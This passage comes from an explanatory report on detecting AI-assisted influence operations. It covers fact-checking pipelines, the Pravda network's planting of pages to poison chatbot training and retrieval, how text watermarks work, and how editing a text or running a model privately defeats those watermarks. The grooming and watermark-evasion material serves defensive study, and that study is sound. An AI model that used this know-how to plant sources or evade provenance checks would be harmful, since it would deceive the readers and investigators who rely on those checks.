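Such errors can fall more heavily on one side of a political dispute. In one of the *TeleTwin* tests, catching eight of the ten channels in a quiet campaign meant also flagging 16.6% of genuine channels, or roughly 30 of them. These included 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, the method that compared words wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so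 the percentages are rough. They still show that investigators need to check errors separately for each community, since an overall false positive rate would hide the differences.

A detector can wrongly flag ordinary accounts that repeat a campaign's story. In each run of the simulated Telegram, 10 to 15 ordinary channels repeated the story after seeing it. Some of these channels were among the detector's false alarms. Iannucci and colleagues likewise point out that unwitting participants, as well as paid ones, can produce signals of coordination. Investigators therefore have to judge each member of a cluster separately rather than treat membership as proof.

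A few checks can help:

- Look for a public explanation, such as an organiser's call to action or a template that supporters could copy.
- Check whether the accounts had different interests and contacts before the campaign, and whether they still do.
- Look for something hidden, such as common ownership, invented staff or a false location.

None of these signs is conclusive. Covert accounts can copy a real movement's template, and bought accounts come with someone else's history. Protesters in a repressive country may have good reasons to hide who they are. Schroeder and colleagues warn that operators could train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of a real movement, which would weaken any check based on behaviour alone.

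### Researchers' loss of access to platform data

Outside researchers built most of these methods on data they can no longer get. Twitter once published archives of the accounts it had removed for suspected influence operations, with their complete tweet histories. Pote and colleagues studied 43 operations from these archives, which the platform has since withdrawn. X has also made its data interface extremely expensive for researchers and stopped disclosing which app sent a post. Adding this information had improved detection in 25 of Pote and colleagues' 26 labelled campaigns.

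The loss also makes the published scores harder to interpret. The labelled campaigns that researchers keep reusing all come from Twitter and from the years before 2023, when campaigns relied mostly on people and simple scripts. They include only operations that Twitter identified, so a method can score well by finding the kind of campaign Twitter already knew how to catch. Nobody outside the company can check how many others Twitter missed.

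Antonakaki and Ioannidis could collect every message from public Telegram channels through the platform's official interface. But Telegram publishes no data on removed accounts, so nobody knows which real channels belonged to a campaign, and they had to invent their own examples. They released message identifiers without the text, which other researchers can use to download any messages the channels have not deleted.

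Schroeder and colleagues propose that regulators require platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behaviour and submit to public audits. An audit could test a platform's detectors on recent campaigns and on genuine movements, using records of devices, logins and payments that outsiders never see. Auditors would need to protect the privacy of the people in those records, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues warn in the same article that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

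## Checking claims, and stories built from true fragments

Comparing accounts can reveal that they act together, but not whether their posts are true. Investigators need fact-checking for that, and programs can now do much of it. These programs work best when a post makes one explicit claim and reliable sources cover the subject. A campaign can make them less effective by leaving readers to draw the false conclusion themselves, or by publishing pages that support its story for the programs to find.

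### How a program checks a claim

Suppose someone posts, "Ashcombe library shut on Friday, days after fitting those horrible lights." (Ashcombe is an invented town.) Most automated fact-checkers would handle the post in four steps:

1. Find a checkable claim. The program extracts "Ashcombe library closed on Friday" and ignores "horrible", which is an opinion. The extraction rules in *CommunityFact* (2026) require short claims that make sense on their own, and no claim at all if nothing in the post qualifies.
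2. Retrieve evidence by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents.
3. Compare the claim with the evidence. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.
4. Give a verdict with its sources, so that a person can check it.

The second step, finding evidence, causes many of the errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four collections of claims. Two Llama models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by human annotators than with search results. On climate claims from social media, the larger of the two was 19 points less accurate with search results than with no evidence.

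Accuracy on one kind of claim also does little to predict accuracy on another. The system with the best average score was right about 71% of claims from the open web but only 37% of the climate claims. A simple classifier given only the wording of the climate claims, and no evidence, was right 60% of the time. That result partly reflects a fault in the test, because the answer could often be guessed from the wording.

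The Llama models are from 2024, but newer ones still need checking. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even when given the source document. Someone therefore has to confirm that the page linked below a verdict supports it. Political claims are even harder to check. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) cites work by DeVerna and colleagues in which models with web search did poorly at verifying such claims unless researchers supplied curated context.

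### Several agents as fact-checkers

Several agents can check a claim separately and vote, or read one another's reasons and debate. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets up a debate between one agent that searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and another that searches the live web. After each round, each agent reads the other's answer and can search again. If they still disagree after three rounds, a judge agent decides.

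*Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (Kula and Tamajka, 2026) describes a system in which three agents label a text and give reasons, and a leader runs a debate if they disagree. The agents have no web search, because the aim is to flag disinformation before any fact-checker has written about it. They therefore judge how a text looks, based on what the models learned in training.

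| Test | Several agents | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues: four sets of 200 claims, GPT-4o mini | 71.0% correct | 47.0% alone; 44.0% with document search |
| The same claims, Llama 3.3 | 74.0% | 58.4% alone; 56.4% with document search |
| Kula and Tamajka: disinformation in 152 Polish texts | 88% | GPT-5.2: 91%; GPT-4: 86% |
| Kula and Tamajka: whether 318 English texts were worth checking | 80% | GPT-4o mini: 79%; Llama 3.1: 72% |
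| Kula and Tamajka: whether 329 Bulgarian tweets made a verifiable claim | 80% | Llama 3.1: 78%; GPT-5.2: 69% |

The large gains in the first two rows probably come more from the evidence than from the debate. With GPT-4o mini, two debating agents averaged 52% without search, 63% with the same search tool and 71% with different tools. An older form of debate without outside evidence lowered Llama 3.3's score from 58.4% to 45.9%. Jeong and colleagues gave their single agent only the document search, so they did not test whether one agent with both tools would do as well as the pair.

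In the Polish test, the team's accuracy differed from GPT-5.2's by only about four texts, which could be chance. The team caught 48 of the 49 disinformation texts, while GPT-5.2 caught 84% at best. But the team also flagged about 17 of the 103 legitimate texts. If 1% of the texts on a platform were disinformation, only about 6% of the team's flags would be right. A system like this could help people choose what to read first, but it would be unsafe to remove posts based on its flags.

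Debate also uses more tokens than simpler methods that run the same model several times. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on general reasoning tasks. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points, but a vote over nine independent answers did at least as well, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a case in which one agent scored 66.7% with 619 tokens and a debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Neither paper tested fact-checking, where agents can also bring in new evidence.

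In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models corrected 64% of the cases in which most agents started out wrong, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. The results suggest that fact-checkers benefit more from varied models and sources than from more rounds of discussion.

### Grouping posts that tell the same story

A campaign can word one claim in thousands of ways. Claim matching saves fact-checkers from checking each version by comparing new posts with claims they have already assessed. A program turns the posts and the claims into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the closest pairs. For example, "They've closed the library in Ashcombe" would match "Ashcombe library closed on Friday".

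A person or a second model then needs to confirm that the two make the same claim. "The lights caused the headaches" and "the lights did not cause the headaches" have similar embeddings but opposite meanings. Dates matter too, since the library may have closed on one Friday and opened on the next. A wrong match can be worse than a single wrong verdict, because the platform may copy the old label onto thousands of posts.

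Narrative clustering needs no earlier fact-check. It groups posts by similarity, and a person or model then describes the story common to each group. Unlike the account clustering described earlier, it groups messages regardless of who posted them. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) reduced about 10,000 tweets about Ukraine to three recurring claims in this way. The tweets had been collected with keywords such as "Ukraine war crimes", so the method could only find stories in tweets that used those terms.

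Some groups can be too broad to fact-check. Kronfeld and colleagues later sorted 20 pro-Russian narratives into six themes, including "Western Manipulation, Hegemony & Moral Decay". A theme like that helps an analyst follow a campaign over time, but a fact-checker can't give it a single verdict because it mixes facts with opinions.

### True statements that suggest a false cause

Now suppose that three accounts in Ashcombe each post one true statement:

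- On Monday, the library switched on its new lights.
- By Thursday, 14 people had phoned the clinic about headaches.
- On Friday, the library closed for two days.

Many readers would conclude that the lights made people ill and that the library closed because of it. A claim-by-claim checker would return "supported" three times and find nothing to refute, because no post mentions a cause. Claim matching wouldn't help either, since the posts are about different things, and a clustering program might put them in separate groups.

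Three other facts point to a different conclusion. In the same four days of the previous week, 15 people had phoned about headaches. Only three of the 14 callers (21%) had visited the library that week, which is about what chance would produce, since 20% of all residents had visited it. The library had also announced in January that it would close for stocktaking.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes checking by logic as limited because a claim can be sound and still mislead readers, who infer more than the premises support. Breaking a text into small claims can keep every statement true but lose what the statements imply together. Formal methods do better with arithmetic. One system in the survey, which checks financial claims, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

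### Defences against misleading fragments

A checker could start by writing down the conclusion a reader would probably draw, and then test it as a claim. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often recover a reader's likely interpretation of a misleading message from the claim and its context. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled people when that depended on missing information.

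Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, tested a way to look for the missing information. For each article, their system retrieves three mainstream news reports from the previous seven days. A language model compares every sentence with every report and writes a short phrase describing a fact in the report that the sentence leaves out. A trained classifier then uses the article, the reports and these phrases to label the article as real or misinformation.

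The system's F1 score, averaged over both labels, was 0.786 on English articles and 0.887 on Chinese ones. The best earlier method designed to detect omissions scored 0.761 and 0.859. Without the retrieved reports, the new system's English score fell by 4.4 points. With the reports but without the phrases, it fell by 3.0 points, which suggests that naming the missing fact helps.

However, the articles' only labels were "real" and "misinformation", so the scores include ordinary fabrications and do not show how many misleading omissions the system caught. The English articles averaged only about 1.5 sentences. The paper reports 81% accuracy in English, but its scores for the two labels imply about 79%.

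Hu and colleagues, whose agents misled other models with true posts, list several further defences that they did not test. One is to trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and flag any causal link that no source supports. Another is to watch for a sudden jump in a model's belief as it reads successive posts.

| Defence | What it would find in Ashcombe | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| State the implied conclusion | "The lights caused the headaches" | Partly: models often recover likely interpretations |
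| Look for missing facts | The usual number of calls; the stocktaking notice | Yes, on articles with general misinformation labels |
| Look for a source that supports the causal link | No source connects the lights to the headaches | No |
| Watch for sudden changes in a model's belief | Perhaps a jump after the third post | No |

The missing-facts test works only if someone has published the facts. If no newspaper reported the stocktaking and the clinic kept its figures private, the system would find no omission. The causal test can flag true reports, because early reports of a real hazard may also lack a source that establishes the cause. A checker should therefore label the link "unsupported", not "false".

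### The Pravda network and planted sources

Operators can also create the evidence that a checker or chatbot will find. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network consists of about 150 Moscow-based sites, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Schroeder and colleagues think the network targets software more than people.

Such pages could affect an AI assistant in two ways. A developer might include them in training data, so that the model learns a false story. Researchers call attempts to cause this "LLM grooming". The assistant might also find the pages when it searches the web to answer a question. This second route works faster, but it is easier to block because a developer can exclude a site from searches without retraining the model.

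NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, started much of the dispute in March 2025 by reporting that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Later that year, The Decoder reported a test of one invented quotation, in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) described the think tank Demos's study of claims from a Russian front group under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested "data voids", subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers during the Latvian election.

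| Test | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Answers repeating the Pravda network's false claims | 33% |
| August 2025 test reported by The Decoder | Chatbots repeating one invented quotation | 6 of 10 |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Answers supporting or amplifying the front group's claims | About 17%; another 52% refuted them |
| GDI | Answers repeating contested or false pro-Kremlin claims in data voids | Claude Sonnet 5: 70%; Mistral Large: 71% |
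| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Answers citing sources that hostile states own or influence | Russian: 34.6%; English: 9.8%; Latvian: 4.0% |

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. This was true for questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and even more so for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits asked too few questions of too few models. For example, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on only ten claims, which were not limited to the Pravda network, and found that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

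Both sides could be right about the questions they asked. Suppose assistants repeat propaganda in 70% of answers about data voids and 2% of other answers. If 1% of users' questions concern data voids, the overall rate is 2.7%. The risk would be low for most users but high for someone asking about an obscure local story. The counts also measure different things, since an assistant can cite a Russian site to rebut it.

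The Latvian study gives some evidence of how hostile-state sources get into assistants' answers. Citations of these sources did not increase before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mainly to the way assistants retrieve sources. The large gap between languages fits this explanation, because a search in Russian returns more Russian state media. None of these rates shows that the Pravda network changed what a model learned in training.

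Automated fact-checkers search the web, so a planted page can become evidence for a false verdict. If five agents all find copies of one article, their agreement rests on one source. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, though it can't cover sites that investigators haven't yet identified. In a data void, "not enough information" is often the right verdict.

### Whether corrections change beliefs

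There is less evidence on what happens after a correct verdict. On some platforms, users can add notes that give context to a misleading post. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) measured what the corrected users posted later, not what they or their readers believed. The study could also have missed a small improvement because its classifier was imprecise. At one setting, the classifier recognised 92% of the false claims in a test set but only 52% of the true ones.

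Kronfeld and colleagues used agents to write and revise replies to pro-Russian narratives. Human judges confirmed that revision improved the replies, but the reported fall in the narratives' strength came from a simulation. In an earlier round, five students chose the replies they thought people were most likely to share. "Card stacking", or presenting only the facts that favour one side, did best. A defender who used it would mislead readers in much the same way as the posts about the library did.

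AI-written corrections could plausibly change beliefs, as chatbots did in the persuasion experiments, but many people who see a false post will never see its correction. In Ashcombe, a correction would also have to mention the idea that the lights caused the headaches before explaining why it is wrong, and some readers might not have thought of that idea before.

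## Watermarks, signed records and labelling rules

AI developers and publishers can attach evidence of origin to content when they create it, whereas fact-checkers start work after a story has appeared. This evidence can be a watermark in the choice of words or a signed record in the file. EU law now requires companies to mark the text their AI systems generate, so investigators can test some suspect articles for a mark. Testing is of little use for short posts, and of no use if the model's operator left the mark out.

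### How a text watermark works

The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is the easiest to follow:

1. Before the model picks each word, software combines a secret key with the preceding word or words to produce a random number.
2. That number divides the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The division changes from one position to the next.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the favoured words, and the model then picks as usual. If many words would fit, it will often pick a favoured one. If only one word fits, the bonus makes almost no difference.
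4. Later, someone with the key reconstructs the division at each position and counts the favoured words.

The tester needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test as:

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))*

*T* is the number of words tested, and *g* is how many of them are favoured. *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours at each position, so unmarked text should contain about *γT* favoured words. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text, so *z* is how many standard deviations *g* lies above the count expected by chance. Real systems mark tokens rather than words, but the arithmetic is the same.

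If *γ* is 0.5, a 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 140 would have a *z* of 5.7, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 130 million times. In a 25-word post, the same 70% share would be 17.5 favoured words against an expected 12.5, and *z* would be only 2. Rounding up, 18 or more favoured words would occur by chance in 2.2% of unmarked posts. A threshold of 18 would therefore wrongly flag about 21,600 of a million human-written posts of that length.

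One short post therefore has too few words to test, but an investigator can pool several. Eight 25-word posts from one account contain 200 words. If each division depends on the four preceding words, the investigator can't check the first four words of each post, which leaves 168 words and a *z* of about 5.2. Pooling works only if the same marked model wrote most of the posts.

A large advantage of watermark tests over detectors that judge style is that the tester can calculate the false positive rate from the laws of chance, without needing thousands of human texts for comparison. However, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the *z* test produces more false positives than expected. One reason is that the test counts the same coincidence several times when a phrase is repeated.

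Editing weakens the mark quickly because changing a word also changes the division for the words after it. If each division depends on the four preceding words, and someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of positions keep their signal. The 200-word text's *z* would fall from 5.7 to about 1.3 on average. OpenAI's own watermark differs in its details, but *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similarly steep loss.

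### SynthID-Text and the marks now in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. It uses the key and the preceding words to score each candidate 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair wins, and ties are broken at random. Later rounds use new scores. To test a text, someone with the key checks whether its words score higher than expected by chance.

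If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" equal probability as the next word, and the tournament has one round with two draws, both draws are the same word half the time. The winner then has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When the draws differ, the chance is 75%. The average is 62.5%, which is slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and the difference accumulates over a long text. With many equally good words, the average approaches 75%. When only one word is correct, it stays at 50% and there is no signal to detect.

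Across many contexts, each word keeps roughly the probability that the model gave it, so the mark should not make the writing worse. Google DeepMind tested this by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's answers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are good evidence that users don't mind the mark, but they don't establish how often a detector would find it in a reposted or edited article.

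OpenAI has published some detection rates for its own method, textGrain. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison.

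Watermark coverage varies by company. By December 2026, all the models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* carried a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, although some older ones may lose the mark under certain settings. Google was already marking most of its generated text in August, according to Information Age. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models have to turn on the mark themselves, which a deceptive operator has no reason to do.

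Most readers can't run the detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to approved regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, among others, and OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Each detector finds only its own company's mark, so an investigator may need to use several. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and err independently, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human text is about 5%.

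A positive result means that a company's model probably processed the text, not that it invented the content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic explains that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, whereas a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude generated every word. If an activist writes in Kurdish and publishes Claude's English translation, the text would therefore test positive, just as a propagandist's would.

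Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by giving the model many carefully varied prompts. A published test detected SynthID-Text on a model he had watermarked himself, but ten versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. One of the most likely explanations is a design choice that hides the mark from this kind of test while leaving it active elsewhere.

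A redesigned test did find a pattern in Fable's word choices that two unmarked Claude models lacked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, mostly in particular conditions, so the result under the planned analysis was "inconclusive". An unmarked model from another developer also produced a pattern of about the same size. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, one developed a similar pattern, which supports the watermark explanation. For now, a regulator who wants to verify a company's claim would do better to demand access to its detector than to rely on outside tests.

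### Signed records for images, video and documents

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed records, which companies call Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI service writes a record of how it made or changed a file. The record includes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the content. If anyone alters the content, its hash changes. The device or service signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and a certificate links that key to an organisation or device. Anyone with a C2PA tool can check the signature and recalculate the hash.

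A valid signature proves that the key holder signed the record and that nobody has since altered the content it covers, but not that the record is true or that the picture shows a real event. For example, someone could photograph a fake image on a screen with a signing camera and get a valid signature. The signer is also often software rather than a person. The credential on a file from Claude shows only that Claude made or processed the file, and it contains no information about the user.

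The record usually travels in the file's metadata, which a platform can remove when it compresses or converts an upload. A screenshot doesn't copy the record either. Viewers get no warning that a record was lost, and the file looks like the many others that were never signed, so a missing record is not evidence that a file is fake.

Developers can reduce this problem by also putting an invisible watermark in the image. OpenAI has paired C2PA records with SynthID watermarks on its images since May 2026. The watermark can survive when the metadata is lost, although it holds less information and editing may still damage it.

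Combining watermarks with signed records works better for images and video than for text. An image has millions of pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing, while a 25-word post has few places where another word would do. People also usually share a picture or clip as a whole, but when they copy a paragraph, they take only the characters and leave behind the file that contains the signature.

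Signatures still help when text stays in its original file. For example, an election office could sign a PDF of its official results, and a journalist could check a suspicious copy against the signature. This would help expose a forged document, but not a network of fake accounts that describes the results in its own words.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Watermarks and signed records apply to content, but platforms could also ask for proof that a person owns each account, which would make it harder for one operator to run thousands. The proof might be an identity document, a biometric scan or a credential from an organisation that has already checked the person.

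In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger provenance among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they do not think proof of personhood is a complete solution. Millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules could also endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers, who may need anonymity to speak safely.

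The article therefore suggests letting people post anonymously after verification. In one possible design, an issuer checks each person once and gives them a digital credential. The person's device uses cryptography to prove to a platform that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The device can also generate a code that stays the same on one platform but differs on others. This lets the platform stop one person from opening many accounts, but it can't learn their name or follow them to another site.

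This protects speakers from the platform better than it protects them from the issuer. If a repressive government issues the credentials, it can refuse them to its opponents. Even a list of applicants could be dangerous. People without accepted documents remain excluded, however good the cryptography is.

Proof of personhood also can't establish who wrote a post or who paid for it. The Internet Research Agency's employees were real people and could have passed such a check in 2016. Operators can rent credentials or buy verified accounts, though the periodic checks that Schroeder and colleagues also propose would make such purchases less reliable.

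They also propose a small subscription fee. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, nearly four times the earlier estimate for having agents write and review 8,913 articles. A state could easily afford that, but a lone operator might not be able to. Payments also leave records. But the fee would deter some genuine users, especially in poor countries.

### The law in December 2026

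The EU, California and China all have marking or labelling rules in force, but they cover different people and different kinds of content.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires for text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems on the EU market or with output used in the EU | Machine-readable marks that make the text detectable as AI-generated | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
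| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI to publish | A visible label on text that informs the public about matters of public interest, with an exemption for human review | 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | A watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens | Open for signature since mid-2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Nothing; it covers images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |
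| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users in China | Visible labels, and hidden labels in file metadata | 1 September 2025 |

**The European Union.** The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, made the only delay to Article 50. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that it gave existing systems until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, an extension that has now expired. Publishers received no extension, but they don't have to label text generated before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

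A text is exempt from visible labels only if a person or editorial organisation reviews its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that automated review does not count and that the responsible person's identity and contact details must be public. A fake news site therefore couldn't qualify by relying on a critic agent or an invented journalist. If LKM Company's network published its political articles today, the company would have to label them or name a real, accountable editor.

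The rule does not cover people acting in a personal capacity. The European Commission applies this exclusion even to someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it or do it as part of their work. On that reading, an unpaid party supporter could publish AI-written political stories without having to label them under the Act.

Article 50 also requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines apply this duty to agents, which must also disclose on whose behalf they act. Swarm agents that argue with voters while posing as citizens could hardly comply. The guidelines are not binding, and when the European Commission (2026) approved their content in July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in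 all EU languages.

The code of practice sets out specific measures for meeting the marking duty. Its roughly 190 early signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they comply. For most images, audio and video online, signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories may restrict the text watermark detector to verified experts because its results are less reliable.

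The threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, excludes most social media posts. A standard 280-character post on X contains about 50 words. The exemption is sensible because the test is weak at that length, but fake accounts mostly produce short posts. Anthropic says its watermark applies to all text from supported models, so some short posts will carry a mark anyway, and pooling an account's posts could still make it detectable.

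The law has already changed what companies do. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research project. OpenAI now describes its rollout of the watermark as a response to the AI Act, although it still calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

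A California law requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, to let users add visible ones, and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must also let users inspect provenance data and must not knowingly strip it where they can feasibly keep it. That should help prevent the loss of C2PA records, but the law doesn't cover campaigns that publish only text.

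China's measures go furthest on visible labels for text. AI services must place a notice at the start or end of the text, at a suitable point within it, or beside it in the interface. A service may omit the notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep records for at least six months. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check files for hidden labels and tell readers if content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output.

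These duties apply to online services in China. An Israeli company, for example, does not become one just by downloading DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and running it on its own computers.

### A campaign that ignores the rules

Suppose a state-backed group downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own servers and uses 1,000 accounts to post about a European election. Watermarking is usually a separate step in the software that runs the model, and the group controls that software, so it can leave the step out. A test for the watermark would then give the same result as it would for human-written text.

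A developer could instead train the model to produce watermarked text, so that the watermark is built into the parameters that people download. Desyatirikov cites research showing that models can learn a watermark this way. But an operator can train the model further, which may weaken or remove the watermark, and older models without one remain available.

The other measures do little better. The group has no reason to sign its images, and a missing signature would not look suspicious. Proof of personhood would be a greater obstacle because it applies to accounts regardless of which model wrote their posts, but a state could pay people for their credentials.

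The group would probably be breaking EU law, because the AI Act covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, and its exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50. To impose a fine, however, an authority would first have to identify the group, prove that it used AI and find assets it could seize. DeepSeek was not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code, and even a developer that signed could not control what someone did with a downloaded model.

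Supporters of marking can reply that it helps even if only honest people and careless operators comply. LKM and several other known operations used commercial models. If a similar network used a marked version of Claude, fact-checkers with access to the detector could test its full-length articles and ask Anthropic to investigate. Signed records also help honest publishers prove that a document is theirs when someone circulates a forged version.

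Marks could also help investigators narrow a search. In the earlier example, a perfect AI detector flagged 10,000 campaign posts and 198,000 honest ones. Suppose 80% of the honest AI posts carried a detectable mark and none of the campaign's did. If investigators set the marked posts aside, 49,600 flagged posts would remain, and about 20% of them would belong to the campaign, up from just under 5%.

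This benefit shrinks if most posts are too short to test. If investigators could find a mark in only 10% of the honest AI posts, 5.3% of the remaining flags would be correct. Setting marked posts aside would also be a mistake if campaign operators learned of it, because they could then use a marked model to avoid scrutiny.

Wider marking may also make investigations harder, because operators who fear detection may move from commercial services to private models, which leave no logs with a company. Readers may come to assume that anything without a mark was made by a person, which would make unmarked propaganda more credible. Platforms can reduce that risk by describing a negative result as "no supported mark found" instead of "written by a person".

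## Combining the evidence and deciding who is responsible

If operators run their model privately and don't watermark its output, an investigator has to build a case from other traces, which are spread across different organisations.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, drafts, uploaded files, log-in locations | Where the text went; work done with other models |
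| Platform | Account creation, devices, log-ins, deleted posts, views | Who wrote the text and who paid for it; activity on other platforms |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, websites, domain records, web archives | Instructions, log-ins, private messages |
| Journalist with a leak | Contracts, payments, internal reports | Whatever the source left out |

Suppose a model provider finds that a user asked for 50 posts praising a minister. The user could be a covert propagandist, a party's press officer or a student writing satire, and may never have published the posts. A platform might find the same posts on 50 accounts that log in from one device. That would suggest the accounts were fake, but it wouldn't show who paid for them. A researcher with only the public posts could show that they resemble one another, but posts by real supporters who copied a template would too. Together, the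 three sets of records would rule out most innocent explanations.

Providers often have the best evidence of intent because operators have to tell the model what they want. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's September 2026 report hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country, but named their institutions and roles in their conversations with the model. Operators also ask chatbots to polish reports for their managers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which such reports revealed how the operators thought about keeping their work secure.

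Other requests reveal much less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

### Two cases that began with a tip

Anthropic found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a civil-society group that investigates the Wagner Group. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station Lengo Songo in 2017. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who was producing political content for the station every day.

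The user's account contained evidence that listeners could not have found. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommend which staff to dismiss after scoring their articles on political criteria. The user also forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie.

These records are strong evidence that a Russian speaker directed work that the station presented as Central African. Anthropic goes further and says the Russian state directed the operation. It judges that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an organisation that inherited some of Wagner's influence work and reportedly came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. It does not explain how it connected the user to Politology.

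The user's coordination with Russian state media supports the general claim that the state directed the operation. To blame the intelligence service, an investigator would also have to establish that the user worked for Politology and that the service controlled Politology. If the investigator were 80% sure of each claim, and the two judgements were independent, the chance that both were right would be 64%.

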